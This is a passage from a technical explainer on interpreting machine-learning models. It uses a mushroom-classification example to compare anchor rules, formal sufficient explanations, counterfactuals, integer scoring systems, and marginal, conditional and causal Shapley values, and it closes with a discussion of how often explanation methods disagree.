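2. It forms candidates by adding one more of the mushroom's own feature values to the rule.
3. It draws samples that satisfy the candidates and checks how often the model repeats its verdict. To save predictions, it concentrates on the candidate with the highest estimated precision and the rival that could still turn out to be better. It stops when the leader is ahead of the rival beyond reasonable doubt, within a small tolerance.
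4. It samples the winner further until the precision is clearly above or below 0.95. If it is below, the search returns to the second step.

The full version keeps several of the best candidates at each step, much like beam search (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). Adding a condition to a rule can never increase its coverage, so favoring short rules is a reasonable shortcut to high coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, looked for the shortest rule with high precision. This shortcut can still miss the best rule (*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, 2021).

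Some rules make a model's faults easy to see. A system for answering questions about pictures correctly answered "dog" when asked what animal a picture showed. The anchor for that answer was the word "What". For this picture, the system answered "dog" to almost any question containing that word, including one about a toenail in a flowchart. For a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

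### How far to trust an anchor

An anchor's precision depends on how the method makes its samples. For tabular data, it fixes the features in the rule and copies the other values from a randomly drawn real row. This keeps combinations among the other features realistic but ignores their connection with the features in the rule. In the two-feature example, the rule "odour = none, therefore edible" has a precision of 0.60 under this sampling, because spore prints are drawn from the whole population and the model classifies the 40% of samples with chocolate spores as poisonous. Of the 60 odourless mushrooms in the population, the model classifies 56 as edible, which gives a precision of 0.93. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations* criticises Anchors for relying on an artificial distribution and proposes rules based on the original one.

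On images of handwritten digits, *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) found anchors "quite overconfident". The required precision was 0.95, but the estimate from the paper's own samples was much lower. The anchor method's estimate probably differs from the paper's because the two sampling methods fill in the missing pixels differently. Each anchor took an average of 454 seconds to compute. *MAnchors* (2025) tries to reduce such times by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

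Anchors can also contradict one another. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original experiments on three tables and, in all three, found overlapping anchors that lead to opposite predictions. These conflicts were often least common with random forests and most common with logistic regression. The two-feature example shows how this can happen. With a required precision of 0.90, measured on the real population, "odour = none" is an anchor for edible and "spore print = chocolate" is one for poisonous. An odourless mushroom with a chocolate spore print satisfies both. The model classifies it as poisonous, but someone with only the two rules couldn't tell which class the model predicts.

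### Rules that always hold

A stricter approach allows no exceptions. Under this approach, a set of features S is sufficient if every permitted input with the same values as x on S gets the same class as x. The set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient set is smaller. Researchers in this field call such sets abductive explanations.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to find a minimal set. A program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. If the rest still guarantee the decision, the feature stays out; otherwise it goes back in. For the foul mushroom with chocolate spores, a program that tries the odour first will drop it, because the chocolate spores are enough. It then has to keep the spore print, because the remaining features would also fit an edible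 mushroom with no odour and brown spores. If it tries the spore print first, it drops that and keeps the odour. Both sets are minimal, and which one the program finds depends only on the order in which it tries the features.

The program has to check the features one after another, because either of the two can be dropped on its own, but dropping both would leave no guarantee.

Each check covers every permitted input, including inputs that nobody has sampled. Some checks compute bounds on the network's outputs. In Bassan and colleagues' toy network, fixing two of three inputs and letting the other range from 0 to 1 keeps the output for class 2 between 46 and 55 and the output for class 1 between 15 and 22. The ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient for class 2. In a large network, such bounds quickly become too loose to be useful, and an exact check is NP-complete, so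 no known method solves all cases quickly. Finding a minimal set takes one check per feature, or 784 checks for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit.

Bassan and colleagues speed this up by merging units that behave alike into a smaller network whose outputs are ranges wide enough to contain the original's. A set sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. Some sets that are sufficient for the original are not sufficient for the small network, so the program gradually enlarges the network and tries to drop more features. They also report that sets from heuristic methods were not sufficient in most cases.

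*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the one-by-one order by considering the features together. Each feature has a maximum reduction, the most that changing it could lower a bound on the margin by which the decision holds. The program drops as many features as it can while keeping the sum of their maximum reductions within that margin. In the two-feature example, the margin is 0.50, because the probability is 1.00 and the threshold is 0.50. One valid bound gives a maximum reduction of 0.40 for the odour and 0.50 for the spore print. Either fits within the margin, but their sum of 0.90 doesn't, so the program correctly drops only one. The spore print's true maximum reduction is only 0.10. In larger problems, such cautious bounds leave unnecessary features in the set.

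FAME therefore repeats the calculation with tighter bounds and can then pass what remains to VeriX+, an older exact program. The table compares this combination with VeriX+ alone on two kinds of network, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Network | Features kept, VeriX+ alone | Seconds | Features kept, FAME then VeriX+ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 224 | 13.7 |
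| digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 114 | 33.8 |
| signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 9.3 |
| signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 138.1 |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but for the fully connected traffic-sign network they were larger. For the convolutional one, FAME alone reached an average explanation size of 322 in 7.4 seconds, and the exact step took over two minutes without reducing it. The group also produced what it believes are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on the CIFAR-10 pictures. The bounds get looser with depth, and all of these networks are far smaller than a current language model.

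These guarantees cover only small changes to the remaining pixels, at most 0.05 per pixel for the digits and 0.01 for the signs, which is too little to turn a white pixel black. Such a guarantee would be useless for a mushroom, since going from foul to odourless changes two one-hot columns by 1 each. FAME can also let these columns range from 0 to 1, but that would presumably include mushrooms that are partly foul or have two odours. A guarantee that covers all of those still holds for real mushrooms, but it may need more features than a guarantee for real mushrooms alone.

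### The smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For an input x, it is the z that minimises

d(x, z), provided that z and x get different classes

where d is a distance such as the number of changed features. A refused loan applicant might learn that the bank's model would have approved the loan if their income had been 3,000 higher, which is more useful to them than a score of −0.2 for income.

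A mushroom's verdict can't change while the mushroom still satisfies any sufficient condition for that verdict. A counterfactual, which is a change that flips the verdict, therefore has to break every sufficient condition the mushroom satisfies.

| Mushroom | Shortest sufficient conditions | Mushrooms covered | Smallest change that flips the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| foul, chocolate | odour = foul; or spore print = chocolate | 40 each | both features |
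| foul, brown | odour = foul | 40 | the odour |
| none, chocolate | spore print = chocolate | 40 | the spore print |
| none, brown | odour = none and spore print = brown | 56 | either feature |

For the foul-smelling mushroom with chocolate spores, neither the odour nor the spore colour is necessary for the verdict, which changes to edible only if both change. Similarly, giving mushroom 137 from the LIME tutorial any of the eight other odours did not change the forest's verdict, so a counterfactual for it has to change at least one feature besides odour.

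The answer also depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the number of changed features, a new odour and a slightly different cap colour count as equally large changes. The nearest input with a different classification may be a mushroom that can't exist. Several changes may be equally small, as they are for the odourless mushroom with brown spores.

### What a pair of scores leaves out

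The Shapley values for the foul mushroom with chocolate spores, 0.352 and 0.172, don't show whether either feature alone would be enough. A second invented model, in which a foul odour always adds 0.587 to the probability and a chocolate spore print always adds 0.287, gives exactly the same scores.

| Mushroom | Original model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| foul, chocolate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| foul, brown | 0.90 | 0.71 |
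| none, chocolate | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| none, brown | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Both models give this mushroom a probability of 1.00, and both have an average prediction of 0.476. With marginal replacement, the waterfall charts would be identical. But in the additive model, chocolate spores are not sufficient for a poisonous verdict, and removing the foul odour is enough to make the mushroom edible. Someone who wants to know whether the verdict depends on the smell needs the rule or the counterfactual. (Logicians have a broader case against Shapley scores along related lines.)

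Rules have the opposite weakness, because they don't show how far a probability is above the threshold. "Odour = foul" guarantees a probability of at least 0.90 and "spore print = chocolate" at least 0.60, yet both are listed as sufficient for poisonous. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 would make chocolate spores insufficient, even though the model's probabilities would stay the same.

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) tries to recover each feature's degree of importance from anchors by scoring it as 1 minus the share of records that satisfy the rule's condition on it. In the two-feature example, the anchor "odour = foul" gives the odour 0.60 and the spore print 0. The equally good anchor "spore print = chocolate" reverses these scores, so they depend more on which rule the search happened to return than on the model.

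Rules also get long when many features each matter a little. Even the improved explanations of the fully connected digit network kept 224 of 784 pixels, too many for anyone to state as a reason. Ribeiro and colleagues expect longer anchors for inputs near the decision boundary. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the method may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too strict, and that dividing measurements into ranges loses detail and creates arbitrary thresholds.

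### Models that need no explanation

Rudin's proposal avoids the choice between scores and rules, because people who can read the model itself don't need an approximation that may be wrong, such as the linear model that predicted a probability of 1.144 for the foul mushroom. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, Berk Ustun and Rudin accept that rules extracted from a black-box model are useful for finding faults. But they object that such rules don't let anyone adapt the model to the needs of a field, for example by limiting its size or ruling out an effect that doctors know to be false.

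Their method, SLIM, produces scoring systems like the ones that doctors use, with a few small whole numbers to add up. It chooses the coefficients λ that minimise

share of training cases misclassified + C₀ × number of coefficients that are not zero

while allowing only whole numbers, here from −10 to 10 for the features. The setting C₀ is easy to interpret. At 0.01, the method will accept up to 81 more errors among the 8,124 mushrooms to get rid of one coefficient. Finding the best whole numbers is a hard search problem, but for the mushrooms a standard solver proved that its answers were the best possible within the ten minutes that Ustun and Rudin allowed.

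| Feature of the mushroom | Points |
|---|---|
| spore print = green | 4 |
| stalk surface above the ring = grooves | 2 |
| population = clustered | 2 |
| gill size = broad | −2 |
| odour = none, almond or anise | −4 |

The "grooves" are presumably the value that the UCI documentation calls silky. This system had 0.0% error on held-out mushrooms. Ustun and Rudin print the rule as "poisonous if score > 3", and *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) repeats it, but the cut-off must be −3. A foul-smelling mushroom with none of the other listed features scores 0, and one with broad gills scores −2, so the printed rule would classify both as edible. Finding this mistake takes a minute of arithmetic, but a similar mistake inside a forest of 500 trees would be much harder to spot.

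With the corrected cut-off, the sufficient conditions are easy to work out. A mushroom with a foul odour scores at least −2 and is always classified as poisonous. So is one with a green spore print, because its 4 points cancel the −4 for a harmless odour. These conditions match the first two of Duch's rules. To be classified as poisonous, a mushroom with a harmless odour and no green print needs either narrow gills and one of the two 2-point features, or broad gills and both. Counterfactuals are also easy to work out. If a foul-smelling mushroom has broad gills and no other listed feature, removing the smell lowers its score from −2 to −6 and changes its classification to edible.

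The ridge model from the same paper, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, is also readable in principle, but it has 113 coefficients. Its largest weights towards poisonous are for a foul odour, narrow gills and a chocolate spore print, and its largest weight overall is 1.33 towards edible, for having no odour. Its error on held-out mushrooms was 1.7%, or about 138 mushrooms. The extra coefficients made it harder to read but no more accurate.

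Chocolate spores have the third-largest weight towards poisonous in the ridge model, but the scoring system, which is also readable, gives no points for them. A readable model shows how it classifies mushrooms, but not which features separate poisonous mushrooms from edible ones in general. It also can't explain a black-box model that a bank or hospital already uses.

### Whether readable models are accurate enough

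Ribeiro and colleagues reply that almost no readable system of rules is suitable for text or images, because there are too many features or the systems are not accurate enough. Giving one pixel a whole number of points would also mean little, since the same pixel can belong to a dog in one picture and a wall in the next. For these inputs, people still usually choose a black-box model and explain it afterwards.

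Results on tabular data are more favourable to Rudin's position. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013), which she co-wrote, disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. It compared ten methods, including random forests, on six datasets. Other methods often failed to beat the paper's method, SLIM, on both accuracy and simplicity, but no method was best on all six datasets. Rudin and Ustun's 2014 comparison used eight datasets, and its only black-box model was a support vector machine with a curved boundary.

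| Dataset | Test error, SLIM | Test error, black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| mushrooms | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| breast cancer | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| bankruptcy | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| spam | 6.3% | 13.7% |

The black-box model was a weak baseline for spam because it had badly overfitted, with an error of only 1.3% on its training data. The 2014 comparison also omits random forests and boosted trees, which are stronger on tabular data. For the mushrooms, however, a better black-box model could not change the outcome, because an error of 0.0% cannot be improved on.

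A harder problem in the same paper shows that a simple model can be less accurate. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a model to detect sleep apnoea from the records of 1,922 patients. They asked for at most ten features, a false alarm rate of at most 20%, and no effects that contradicted medical knowledge. Of nine methods, only SLIM and the lasso met all the requirements in training. In the tests, SLIM detected 61.7% of cases and the lasso 47.5%. But a ridge model with 110 coefficients detected 68.7%, with a lower false alarm rate than SLIM (21.1% against 25.1%). The doctors had asked for a tool that their colleagues could understand quickly, so they may well have considered the loss of accuracy acceptable.

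## What replaces a feature that is taken away

A mushroom classifier needs a value in every column, so an explanation method cannot delete a mushroom's odour and run the forest on the other 21 features. It has to replace the odour with another one or a mixture of odours. In the two-feature example, the choice of replacement determines whether the chocolate spore print's score is half or nine tenths of the odour's score.

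### Five ways to remove an odour

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, differ in only three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain (such as a single prediction or the model's error), and how to turn the results into scores or a set of features. The choices are independent, and the researchers built more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

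The table below compares ways to remove the odour from the foul-smelling mushroom with chocolate spores while keeping its spore print. The invented model returns 1.00 if the replacement odour is foul and 0.60 otherwise, so the result depends only on how often the replacement is foul.

| What replaces the odour | Where methods use it | Chance that it is foul again | Expected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
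| the odour of a reference input, here "none" | Shapley values with a reference input | 0% | 0.60 |
| any odour except the original one | LIME for tables | 0% | 0.60 |
| any odour, all equally likely | Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method | 50% | 0.80 |
| the odour of a random mushroom (marginal replacement) | KernelSHAP | 40% | 0.76 |
| the odour of a random mushroom with chocolate spores (conditional replacement) | SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it | 90% | 0.96 |

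LIME's library sometimes draws the foul odour again but counts it as unchanged, so no sample with a changed odour is foul. Covert and colleagues object that this doesn't fully remove a feature, because the replacement depends on the value it replaces. An odourless mushroom with chocolate spores would get a foul odour instead, and the model would return 1.00. Two mushrooms that differ only in odour therefore get different predictions, 0.60 and 1.00, after the odour is removed. Under the other four rules, both get the same prediction.

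When several features are missing, marginal replacement copies all their values from one real mushroom. The copied values are therefore compatible with each other, though they may not be compatible with the features that stay. An older method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each missing feature separately. In the two-feature example, its expected prediction with both features missing is 0.556, while the true average is 0.476.

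The literature has several names for these rules. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) calls marginal replacement "interventional" and the use of a reference input "baseline". Other researchers call conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold".

### The scores under conditional replacement

Under conditional replacement, the expected prediction for a known foul odour comes from the 40 foul mushrooms alone. Of these, 36 have chocolate spores and 4 have brown ones:

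(36 × 1.00 + 4 × 0.90) / 40 = 0.99

For a known chocolate spore print, it comes from the 40 mushrooms with chocolate spores:

(36 × 1.00 + 4 × 0.60) / 40 = 0.96

The average prediction is still 0.476, and the prediction with both features known is still 1.00.

| Order | Expected prediction at each step | Credit for odour | Credit for spore print |
|---|---|---|---|
| odour, then spore print | 0.476 → 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.514 | 0.010 |
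| spore print, then odour | 0.476 → 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.484 |
| average of the two orders | | 0.277 | 0.247 |

The two features' scores are 0.352 and 0.172 with marginal replacement. They are closer together with conditional replacement because each feature nearly determines the other, so whichever comes first gets almost all the credit.

The difference is easier to see with a model that ignores spores. Suppose it returns 1.0 for every foul mushroom and 0.1 for every odourless one. Its average prediction is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the scores for the foul mushroom with chocolate spores must add up to 1.0 − 0.46 = 0.54.

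If the odour is known to be foul, the expected prediction is 1.00 under either rule. With marginal replacement, knowing the spore print doesn't change the expected prediction, because 40% of the replacement odours are foul, as in the whole population. With conditional replacement, the odours for a mushroom with chocolate spores come only from the 40 mushrooms with such spores. Of these, 36 smell foul, so the expected prediction is (36 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.91.

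| Replacement | Order | Expected prediction at each step | Credit for odour | Credit for spore print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | odour first | 0.46 → 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.54 | 0 |
| marginal | spore print first | 0.46 → 0.46 → 1.00 | 0.54 | 0 |
| marginal | average | | 0.54 | 0 |
| conditional | odour first | 0.46 → 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.54 | 0 |
| conditional | spore print first | 0.46 → 0.91 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
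| conditional | average | | 0.315 | 0.225 |

Conditional replacement assigns the spore print more than 40% of the credit for the prediction, even though the prediction would have been the same with any other spore print.

### The case for a score of zero

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard it as a mistake to give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. In their example, two features are always either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model returns the first. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and conditional replacement gives each feature a score of 0.25, although the model doesn't use the second.

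This is consistent with Shapley's dummy condition, which gives zero to a feature that never changes the expected prediction. The condition applies to v, the table of expected predictions, not to the model itself. In the model that ignores spores, a chocolate spore print raises the expected prediction from 0.46 to 0.91 under conditional replacement, so spore print is not a dummy by Shapley's definition. Janzing and colleagues reply that users care about which features the model uses.

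Their main argument separates a mushroom's real features from the values that someone enters into a program. In nature, odour and spore print go together because both depend on the species. The program's output depends only on the entries, and a user can change the entry for the spore print without touching the entry for odour. To find out what some entries do, one should therefore set them and let the others vary as they usually do. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone sets instead of merely observing it, the expected output is

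E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here S is the set of known features. X_rest is drawn from the whole population regardless of the values in S, which is called marginal replacement. The formula doesn't require knowing how odour and spores are related in nature, because the only causal fact it uses is that the entries determine the output.

Lundberg and Lee treated marginal replacement as a fast approximation to conditional replacement. Janzing and colleagues argued that marginal replacement is the correct method and should be used instead of conditional replacement. They wanted to stop others from "improving" SHAP by bringing it closer to conditional replacement.

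Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also found that conditional scores can be nonzero for features a model doesn't use. Their linear model, trained on records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten features, but the other seven got nonzero scores. If a bank removed a protected characteristic from its lending model, these scores could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model still used it.

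Their other objection concerns rare values. Suppose the mushroom table contained precise measurements and no two mushrooms shared a value in any column. Any single known feature would then identify one mushroom, so whichever came first would get all the credit. Averaging over all orders would give every feature the same score, even those the model ignores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had this effect. Treating similar values as equal helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different scores depending on how similar the values had to be, and they found no clear way to choose that threshold.

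Shapley's uniqueness theorem leaves the choice of the value function v open, so "The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proves a separate uniqueness theorem for the method it recommends, which compares the mushroom with a single reference input. In the two-feature example, this method gives the same scores as integrated gradients. For any model, averaging the method's scores over references drawn from the population gives the marginal scores.

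### The case against mushrooms that do not occur

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that v should be close to the model's prediction when only some features are known. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knows only that a mushroom has chocolate spores should expect the original two-feature model to return 0.96. Marginal replacement gives 0.76, because it is calculated as if 60% of such mushrooms were odourless, when only 4 in 40 are. Aas and colleagues warn that ignoring dependence between features can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

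Covert and colleagues go further and argue that only conditional replacement is consistent with the rules of probability. Under those rules, the expected predictions for chocolate and brown spores, weighted by how common each is, must average to the overall mean. Conditional replacement gives that mean, 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.153 = 0.476, but marginal replacement gives 0.4 × 0.76 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.556. This is a good argument if v stands for what an observer should believe, but Janzing and colleagues want v to describe what happens when someone changes the entries.

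In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object to the artificial inputs themselves. Marginal replacement combines parts of different records. The resulting cases are often unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for them may mean little. In the two-feature example, only 4 of the 100 mushrooms are odourless with chocolate spores. If the model returned 0.10 for them instead of 0.60, the spore print's marginal score for the foul mushroom would fall from 0.172 to 0.032, while its conditional score would fall only from 0.247 to 0.232.

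Their best evidence comes from artificial data with 20 features, in which 1% of the cases were outliers. In an ordinary case, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five were readings of the opposite value. A forest built to detect outliers classified every case correctly, and an explanation counted as correct if the first five features got the five highest scores. With marginal replacement, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was hardly any noise, and about two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement produced far fewer wrong explanations.

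The test is fair, but it suits the paper's argument unusually well because an outlier detector reacts to unusual combinations of feature values, and marginal replacement creates them. The method was therefore partly explaining outliers that the replacement had created. A classifier that mostly adds up separate effects would be affected less.

More generally, a model can behave differently on unrealistic samples than on real inputs, and so mislead explainers that rely on them.

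Frye and colleagues also compared two neural networks that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They had trained the second to depend less on sex, but its predictions matched the first's for 98.5% of the data. With marginal replacement, the average score for sex was zero in the second network. With conditional replacement, the two networks had similar scores. The zero could reassure an auditor even though the two networks gave nearly everyone the same prediction, perhaps because other features, such as marital status, can stand in for sex.

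The same disagreement appears in the mushroom example if the eight mixed mushrooms are left out. A model that reads only the odour and one that reads only the spore print can make identical predictions for all 92 remaining mushrooms. Conditional replacement gives each feature 0.274 in both models. Marginal replacement gives the whole 0.548 to whichever feature the model reads. The conditional scores better describe how the models treat real mushrooms, but a programmer can't use them to find which column to repair.

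### Estimating the conditional scores

Conditional scores are hard to compute. In the two-feature example, 40 mushrooms have a foul odour, but in a table with 22 features, few or no other records may match 15 known values. Marginal replacement avoids this problem, and according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it is the default in recent releases of widely used software. The same paper names shapr, an R package with many conditional estimators, as an alternative.

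Some estimators draw realistic replacements, for example from similar training records or from a second model that has learned which values occur together. Others train a regression model to predict the classifier's output from the known features alone. If this model minimises squared error, its predictions approach the conditional averages. The most accurate version usually trains a separate regression for every subset of features, which takes a long time.

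*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained to make predictions on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN receives the training records and the new cases, and predicts the missing column in a single pass. For each subset, it receives only the known features and the classifier's outputs.

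Nobody knows the true conditional scores for real data, so the comparison used the error between each estimate of v and the model's actual prediction. Even a perfect method has some error on this measure, because a few features rarely determine the prediction. On a table of abalones (a kind of shellfish) with eight features, several of them closely related body measurements, TabPFN's error was 1.14, against 1.18 for the best earlier method. TabPFN took about four minutes instead of twelve hours, but it ran on a graphics processor rather than an ordinary one. Marginal replacement had an error of 9.14, which shows how different the marginal and conditional targets are when features are closely related.

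TabPFN did less well when the model being explained was made of decision trees, whose output changes in steps. Olsen and Christensen call it only slightly worse there, but its lowest error on a forest trained on wine data was 0.129, against 0.071 for a tree-based regression. Two of the three TabPFN versions did about as badly as marginal replacement, which scored 0.145. On a census table with 14 features, TabPFN came closer to the best methods and took three days instead of 35. For the mushroom forest, tree-based regression would be the safer choice. TabPFN would also need a way to sample subsets, since running it on all four million would take far too long.

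Sometimes the table's structure makes part of the estimation unnecessary. *RelShap* (2026) covers tables in which one column determines another, as a species column might determine odour. Its worked example uses the model αX₁ + βX₂, where X₁ determines X₂. With marginal replacement, the score of X₂ is β(b − 2.5), where b is the value of X₂ and 2.5 is its average. RelShap moves half of this score to X₁, because knowing X₁ also gives X₂. When only X₂ is known, the method still draws X₁ from the whole population, so it is a compromise between marginal and conditional replacement.

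*ExplainerPFN* (2026) works towards a tabular foundation model that estimates feature importance without access to the explained model. Such an estimator can't check the explained model's output for combinations of feature values that are missing from the records, and marginal scores depend on those outputs.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither rule is right in general. They recommend marginal replacement for explaining a particular model, which they consider the usual case, and conditional replacement for learning about the world that the data describe.

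Their first example is a bank's model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, set them to the population average one by one, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is guaranteed in a linear model, because a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is the amount the test removes. The example still supports their advice, since a refused applicant gains nothing from changing an entry that the bank's model ignores.

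The second example used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated response to a drug, so the 40 genes that caused the response were known. The model was a lasso, which tends to keep one of several related genes and drop the others. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave credit to related genes that the model had dropped. But a model that spreads its weights over related genes did about as well with marginal scores. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

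Conditional scores also depend on which columns the user includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it got a score although the model didn't use it, and the other scores fell. Likewise, for the model that ignores spores, foul odour gets 0.54 if the explanation covers only odour, but 0.315 if it also covers the spore print.

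For a mushroom classifier, a programmer who suspects a fault in the spore print column needs marginal scores. A forager who doesn't want to wait overnight for a spore print can use conditional replacement to find out how much the odour alone reveals about the prediction. For the forager, the expected prediction of 0.99 for a foul odour is more useful than the final score. An auditor may want both kinds of score, since a protected characteristic with a marginal score of zero and a large conditional score suggests that the model is using substitutes for it. If the features are independent, marginal and conditional replacement give the same scores.

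### Scores that use causal knowledge

Neither rule shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world and other features changed as a result. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore defines v by setting the known features to their values and letting the features they cause change in response. The scores then depend on assumptions about which features cause which. The scores for the original two-feature model and the foul mushroom with chocolate spores are as follows.

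| Assumption | Expected prediction, odour set to foul | Expected prediction, spores set to chocolate | Odour score | Spore print score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the species determines both | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.352 | 0.172 |
| the spores influence the odour | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.252 | 0.272 |
| the odour influences the spores | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.377 | 0.147 |
| each influences the other | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.277 | 0.247 |

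If the spores and the odour have a common cause, such as the species, the causal scores equal the marginal scores, because giving a mushroom chocolate spores would not change its species or its odour. If the spores and the odour influence each other, the causal scores equal the conditional scores. If the spores influence the odour but not the reverse, the causal scores match neither the marginal nor the conditional scores.

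The method can also separate direct from indirect effects. In the second row, the spore print's 0.272 is the sum of a direct effect of 0.172, from the model's use of the spore print, and an indirect effect of 0.100, from the spores making a foul odour more likely. In the model that does not use the spore print, the whole effect would be indirect.

Asymmetric Shapley values keep conditional replacement but use causal knowledge to choose the orders, averaging only over those in which causes come before their effects. If the spores influence the odour, only the order with the spore print first remains, and the scores are 0.484 for the spore print and 0.040 for the odour. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes such scores for data with many genes. It states that the asymmetric and ordinary scores are identical with marginal replacement, which is true for models whose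 effects add up but not for the two-feature model. There, putting the spore print first gives marginal scores of 0.284 and 0.240, while the ordinary ones are 0.172 and 0.352.

A mushroom's species is clearly the common cause of its features, so causal scores add nothing to marginal ones. Causal scores are more useful for a loan applicant whose savings would grow if their income rose, provided the bank can justify its assumptions about what causes what.

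## Whether the methods agree and repeat their results

Different methods produce different feature scores for the same mushroom. The table shows the results for the foul-smelling mushroom with a chocolate spore print in the two-feature example.

| Method | Setting | Odour score | Spore print score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | all samples count equally | 0.64 | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| LIME | each change halves a sample's weight | 0.57 | 0.27 | 2.1 |
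| LIME | almost only single changes count | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| Shapley values | marginal replacement | 0.352 | 0.172 | 2.0 |
| Shapley values | conditional replacement | 0.277 | 0.247 | 1.1 |
| integrated gradients | reference: odourless, brown spores | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| integrated gradients | reference: population average | 0.312 | 0.132 | 2.4 |

The odour has the highest score in every row, but that score ranges from almost the same as the spore print's to four times as large. Less common settings can reverse the order. For example, integrated gradients gives the odour a score of zero when the reference is a foul-smelling mushroom with brown spores.

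Scores can differ because the methods measure different things. LIME's 0.40 is the drop in probability when only the odour changes, while the Shapley value of 0.352 is a share of the gap between this prediction and the average one. Scores from a single method can also differ because of its settings, such as the kernel width or the reference input. Some settings, including the choice between marginal and conditional replacement, also change what the score measures.

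Random sampling adds noise that the hand calculations don't have. With 5,000 equally weighted samples, LIME's odour score would typically be off by about 0.003. A marginal Shapley value based on 100 randomly drawn mushrooms would typically be off by about 0.03. Both errors are small compared with the effect of the kernel width, which can change LIME's score by 0.24. Noise is the easiest of these causes to identify because taking more samples reduces it but not the other differences.

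Two methods can rank features in opposite orders without either being wrong. Suppose a model adds 0.30 for a feature value that 90% of mushrooms have and 0.10 for one that only 10% have, and this mushroom has both. LIME gives them 0.30 and 0.10, but their Shapley values are 0.03 and 0.09, because the common value moves this mushroom's score only slightly from the average.

### How often methods disagree

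Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they would call a disagreement. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs. All but one thought the numerical values from different methods were not directly comparable. The researchers turned these answers into six measures of disagreement.

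| Measure | What it shows for two lists of scores |
|---|---|
| feature agreement | share of the top k features that are in both lists |
| rank agreement | share that are in both lists at the same position |
| sign agreement | share that are in both lists with the same sign |
| signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign |
| rank correlation | similarity of the whole order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) |
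| pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order |

Any two rows of the mushroom comparison would score a perfect 1 on all six measures, so the measures don't distinguish a lead of 1.1 from a lead of 4.

The group then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Two of the four datasets were tables, one with seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants (COMPAS) and one with 20 features for 1,000 German loan applicants. The researchers used large samples, so noise probably explains little of what they found.

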